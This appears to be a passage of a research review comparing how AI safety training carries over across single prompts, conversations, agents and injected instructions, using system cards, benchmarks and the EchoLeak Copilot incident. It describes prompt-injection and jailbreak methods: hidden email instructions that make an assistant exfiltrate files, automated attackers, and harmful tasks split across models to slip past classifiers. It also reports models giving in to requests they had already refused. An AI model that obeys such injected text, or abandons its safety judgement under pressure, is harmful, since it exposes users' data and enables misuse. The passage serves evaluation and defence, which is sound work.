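Each of the three factors can change the outcome when researchers hold the other two roughly constant. Data made the difference for the 3B Qwen model, where fine-tuning on conversations raised the conversation score by 29 points, compared with 9 for fine-tuning on single turns. Data also made the difference for LLaVA, where fine-tuning on VLGuard eliminated the FigStep failures that remained after fine-tuning on a text-only set.

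The main evidence that the training objective matters comes from *TRACE*, which compared methods trained on the same 400 examples. Adding only its token weighting to DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, cut the multi-turn attack success rate on Llama from 59% to 41%. Removing the weighting from TRACE raised the rate from 27% to 50%. The result also depended on λ, which sets how much credit passes back to earlier words. The success rates were 44%, 27% and 40% with λ at 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The researchers explored settings on Llama and reported these comparisons on the same seven attacks, so the Llama result could overstate the benefit, but similar settings also worked on the other four models.

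A training objective that helps with one kind of data can hurt with another. When Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the model's conversation score rose from 42% to 56% if the training used conversations, but fell from 22% to 17% if it used single turns.

The starting model matters at least as much, since the same recipe gave sharply different results on different models in the experiments on tool calls, images and audio. Size and architecture can't be the only reasons. Hermes 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with different later training, yet its harmful tool calls fell by nearly three times as many points as those of Meta's own version. A model's earlier training evidently affects how well safety training carries over.

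Closely matched internal representations may be what the better models have in common, and Xu and colleagues' earlier experiment on images supports this. Balaji and colleagues found an exception, in which text unlearning cut the success rate of image attacks on LLaVA from 86% to 1% although the model's internal representations of harmful images hardly changed. They suggest that the training moved the point near the output where the model either refuses or complies. That might also explain why new styles of picture got around the protection so easily.

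None of these studies varied all three factors together. For example, nobody has reported training with TRACE's objective on SaFeR-Steer's conversations, so it is unclear whether a better objective would reduce the need for multi-turn data or add to its benefits.

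## Tests and incidents involving released systems

Outsiders can't run training experiments on the leading commercial models, so they rely on tests of the finished products. The most detailed public evidence is in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. These now give separate results for several surfaces.

### Claude Fable 5.1 in single prompts and conversations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two products that share one model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic ran its tests of harmful requests without the extra safeguards, so the results are for the model itself. It tested the model both with no system prompt and with the prompt from its claude.ai chat product,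 which includes safety instructions.

The single-turn test uses prompts on 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures how often the model replies without helping with the harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 replied harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful prompts, compared with 97.09% for the earlier Mythos 5, so its failure rate was nearly twice as high. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%, almost the same as Fable 5.

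Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details in harm-reduction advice. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failing replies discouraged drug use. The model also refused none of the harmless prompts when it had no system prompt, so it may simply have become more willing to discuss sensitive subjects.

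In the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives pass rates without a system prompt for three subjects.

| Subject | Single turn, Mythos 5 | Single turn, Fable 5.1 | Conversation, Mythos 5 | Conversation, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
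| Child safety | 100% | 99.90% | 89% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.67% | 99.30% | 54% | 60% |
| Elections | 100% | 99.67% | 93% | 90% |

Both models passed nearly every single-turn test on suicide and self-harm but little more than half of the conversations. The larger number of replies in a conversation explains only part of this gap. If each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being safe, a ten-reply conversation would pass 93% of the time, and the pass rate would fall to 60% only after more than 70 replies. The simulated user also tries to draw out unsafe replies, and Anthropic grades conversations on each subject by a separate set of rules. The difference between 99% and 60% therefore doesn't measure how much safety is lost in moving to conversations.

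Anthropic describes the multi-turn results as comparable to those of Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The test is too imprecise to rule out larger changes. For example, the score for suicide and self-harm rose by 6 percentage points between the models, but each score has a margin of error of 14 points. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the gain is about 20 points.

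Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes gave in to requests it had already refused. It was somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to accept an academic or historical reason for a harmful request. Anthropic lists sticking to a safety judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

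The claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5.1's pass rate in conversations from 60% to 94% on suicide and self-harm and from 84% to 100% on child safety. On elections, the rate went from 90% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. Written instructions can therefore make up for much of the gap in training in some conversations, but a developer who builds on the model without them gets a noticeably less safe system.

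### Using one score to stand for another

Anthropic's tests of harmful requests to agents show how much models' safety rankings can change from one test to another. If a model's single-turn score were a good guide to its safety elsewhere, the rankings would be roughly the same on every test. The coding test has 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times, and the computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks that the model would carry out through a screen or a command line.

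| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to typed requests | 94.67% | 96.34% | 96.67% | 97.09% |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 90.3% | 83.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 85.71% | 93.75% | 84.68% | 85.71% |

Of the four models, Opus 5 was the least safe as a coding agent but the safest when using a computer. Fable 5.1 did worst on typed requests but scored within half a point of Mythos 5 on both agent tests. The models' scores on typed requests were a poor guide to how they behaved as agents.

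Some of the difference in rankings comes from the choice of subjects. The coding test is entirely about cybersecurity, while the computer-use test covers surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, so a model could behave the same way on every surface and still rank differently. The drop in Fable 5.1's single-turn score is also hard to compare with its multi-turn results, because disordered eating contributed to the drop but has no numerical multi-turn score. Anthropic's experts review multi-turn conversations on that subject by hand.

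The uneven results mean that a single-turn score can't replace tests in other formats, but they don't prove that safety training failed to carry over. To measure carry-over, a developer would have to give the model the same requests in each format and grade the replies by the same rules, as some of the experiments on images and speech did.

### Injected instructions and fallback models

Fable 5.1's single-turn score fell, but its resistance to indirect prompt injection improved. Anthropic reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from submissions to Gray Swan's public competitions and chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5 and 4.8% for Opus 5. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others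 had rates between 24% and 53%.

If the argument from authorship is right, these scores can change independently of refusals, and Fable 5.1's results fit that. But its injection scores also varied widely between tests. The next table adds four tests from the same system card and gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded. All the models reasoned before answering, and none had Anthropic's extra filters against injections.

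| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | – |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Web browser, attacks made on an older model | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

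The automated attacks came from Shade, a Gray Swan program that practises on the same scenarios it is later tested on and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this far easier for the attacker than real conditions, where attackers don't know the exact task and risk detection with every attempt. Even so, more than half of the newer coding attacker's attacks succeeded against a model that resisted 99.9% of the benchmark's attacks.

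Most of the successful coding attacks were against an older model rather than Fable 5.1. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possibly dangerous, the product has an older model answer it instead. In the test with the newer coding attacker, the older model, Opus 4.8, handled about 64% of the requests, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This implies that roughly 89% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 worked.

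Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifier determined which requests reached it, and the ones that looked most like attacks on software may also have been the most effective injections. The result shows that a safeguard against one danger can increase exposure to another, since a filter meant to stop users from misusing the model's hacking skills passed the work to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

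Fallbacks had less effect on the Gray Swan benchmark than in the browser test, where 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, fallbacks occurred in 23% of runs, and attacks rarely succeeded, at about the same rate whichever model answered.

The products also have defences that these figures leave out. One filter, which inspects tool outputs before the model acts on them, cut the newer coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, Anthropic combined this filter with a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

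Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Someone testing Fable 5.2 may therefore get responses from any of the three models.

### GPT-6 and tests with unfamiliar attackers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results separately for different settings. Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations taken from real use, and better on tasks with tools, multi-turn jailbreaks and injected instructions. It also generally improved on requests that combined text and images, although its score in the hate category fell by an amount that was not statistically significant.

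Among developers' own results, the jailbreak tests come closest to measuring carry-over. OpenAI trained Astra on attacks written by other models, then tested it with a fixed set of single prompts, half of them from an attacker not used in training. It also tested Astra with multi-turn attackers that adapt to the model's answers. These attackers were not used in training either, and OpenAI says they were quite different from those that were. When a test allows several attacks, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

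OpenAI considers the improvement promising evidence that robustness generalises. It is good evidence that the training carried over to new attackers, but weaker evidence that it carried over to new surfaces, because the card doesn't establish whether the training attacks were single prompts, conversations or both.

Astra's improvement over older models is also partly due to the choice of attacks. OpenAI used attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If that set was made in the same way, some of the gap reflects how the attacks were chosen.

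OpenAI divides injections into direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, which appear in third-party content. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, while its predecessor resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks.

GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, also scored 99.99% on direct attacks, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). But 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded against it, about 14 times the rate for Astra, assuming that OpenAI used the same test for both. Two models with identical scores on typed attacks can therefore differ greatly in how they handle instructions from other sources. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks for GPT-5.6.

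Images and voice get less attention than text. The Fable 5.1 card has no separate safety score for harmful requests made in images or speech, although the model accepts images. OpenAI's 2024 comparison of typed and spoken requests to GPT-4o is still unusually direct for a developer's own test.

### Long conversations in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. Its statement covered ordinary use, including by people in distress, as well as deliberate attacks. A person in a mental health crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours without trying to bypass its safeguards.

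OpenAI's tests had already begun to include long exchanges. The system card for GPT-5, released the same month, reports results on two sets of harmful requests. OpenAI describes the newer set as "highly multiturn" and deliberately harder than the standard one. Because the sets differ in difficulty as well as length, the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much a longer conversation weakens the model's safeguards.

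Later tests come closer to the problem that OpenAI described. OpenAI's report on a 2026 update to GPT-5.6 added mental health tests in which a simulated user responds to the model. For Astra, OpenAI built test conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals what the user intends. A model that judged each message separately would usually miss the danger, so these conversations test something that single prompts can't teach directly. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these conversations.

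OpenAI has also changed the system around the model. A safeguard called safety context now combines warning signs from different conversations, so signs from earlier chats may still count when a user starts a new one. OpenAI tested Astra with and without this safeguard. Only a comparison like this can show whether a product became safer in long conversations because of better training, the extra information or both.

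### Comparing one release with the next

Developers often revise their tests, usually for good reasons, since old tests become too easy and misuse changes. But the revisions make it hard to compare results on one surface over time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 introduced an updated multi-turn test on surveillance, and its card for Opus 5 added a new set of conversations about elections. The Fable 5.1 card replaced the test on influence operations with one that has 16 scenarios and counts partial help as a failure. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

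Anthropic reduces the problem by running older models on the revised tests, so its tables can differ from those in earlier cards. Comparisons within one card are therefore much safer than comparisons between cards, but mistakes in the test itself can still affect them. Gray Swan found that models had been able to reason in some earlier runs labelled as having no reasoning, and the Fable 5.1 card gives corrected figures.

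The choice of models can also affect a comparison. People who enter Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models tend to look weaker on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. It also notes that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had additional protection, so differences between companies may reflect safeguards in their products as much as the training of their models.

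None of these cards shows the effect of single-turn text data. Anthropic describes its training material only broadly, as a mix of public, private and machine-generated data, and says that it trains the model further to follow its stated values. If a new model resists injections better, the developer may have trained it on injections, improved its general reasoning or changed a filter. The browser test is a partial exception because Anthropic says the model never saw those 110 environments in training, though it may have trained on many similar ones.

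### Tests by outside organisations

Outside testers can choose attacks that the developer didn't think of, but they often work under the developer's conditions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic required outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. The security company 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts on cybersecurity and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used its Shade program to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 questions whose answers had both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

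The success rate in chat was 1%, compared with 57% when a version of Shade planted instructions for a coding agent. The attackers had different training and goals, so the 56-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the attack surface. It does show that calling a model resistant to an attack program would be misleading without saying where the program could reach it.

PromptArmor, a security company, has a benchmark that tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attackers' goals include stealing data and running ransomware, and software checks whether they achieve them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes the benchmark as the only known one on which injection attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and "only known" is its own assessment. If it is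 right, Gemini 4 Carbon had perfect scores on other benchmarks but was still vulnerable in longer, more realistic tasks. Shi and colleagues at Google found the same risk of overestimating a model's security when they tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks written for an older model.

### An injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, put companies' real documents at risk, whereas benchmarks test attacks in simulated accounts. *AI Safety & Security*, an introduction to the field, calls it the first known injection attack on a live system that needed no action by the victim. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email, those instructions could make it collect internal files and send them outside the company.

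Security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, and there is no known theft of data through it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The attack still matters for carry-over because its email got past a Copilot classifier meant to detect injected instructions. Data then left through a Microsoft web address that the system trusted.

Better refusal training would have done little to prevent this attack, because an employee might legitimately ask Copilot to find and read the same files. The attack worked because Copilot could follow instructions in a stranger's text, read private files and send data out. Removing any one of these three conditions would have stopped it, even with the same model.

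A single case like this proves that the failure seen in simulations could also happen in a widely used product, but it can't show how common such flaws are. Researchers publish the attacks that work, companies have reasons not to disclose others, and a victim may never notice that an assistant has leaked something.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

People can agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether it was a jailbreak. That question became politically important soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The US government responded to a reported jailbreak technique with export controls, and the model became unavailable for a time. It returned in July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

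One source of disagreement is that what counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer trained the model to refuse, so the same reply can be a jailbreak under one policy and allowed under another. Anthropic's policy changed within months. The company carried over restrictions from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 but listed an exception that lets the newer model look for security flaws in source code for any user. When Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to find known flaws and demonstrate some of them, Anthropic did not count this as a failure.

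Another question is which part of the system failed. Fable 5 relied on classifiers as well as the model's own training. If a request gets past a classifier and the model gives an answer it was never trained to withhold, that exposes a gap in the product but is not evidence that refusal training failed. The July fix was a new classifier, so the 99% figure measures how well that classifier worked against one technique. It does not show whether the model itself had become more likely to refuse.

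People may also disagree about how much harm an answer must make possible. Anthropic now grades jailbreaks by severity and reports no evidence of one at the critical level for Fable 5.1. Ten test sessions by outside experts show how difficult the grading can be. The safeguards blocked any request that stated the harmful goal, so the testers never revealed it to Fable 5.1. In four sessions, they produced a working attack on software by taking mostly harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 and using a less capable model for the decisive steps.

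Few of Fable 5.1's individual replies were ones it should have refused, but judged by the outcome, the safeguards failed in four sessions out of ten. The attack success rate for these sessions would therefore be 0% if the judge scored individual replies and 40% if the judge scored outcomes. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little to the danger.
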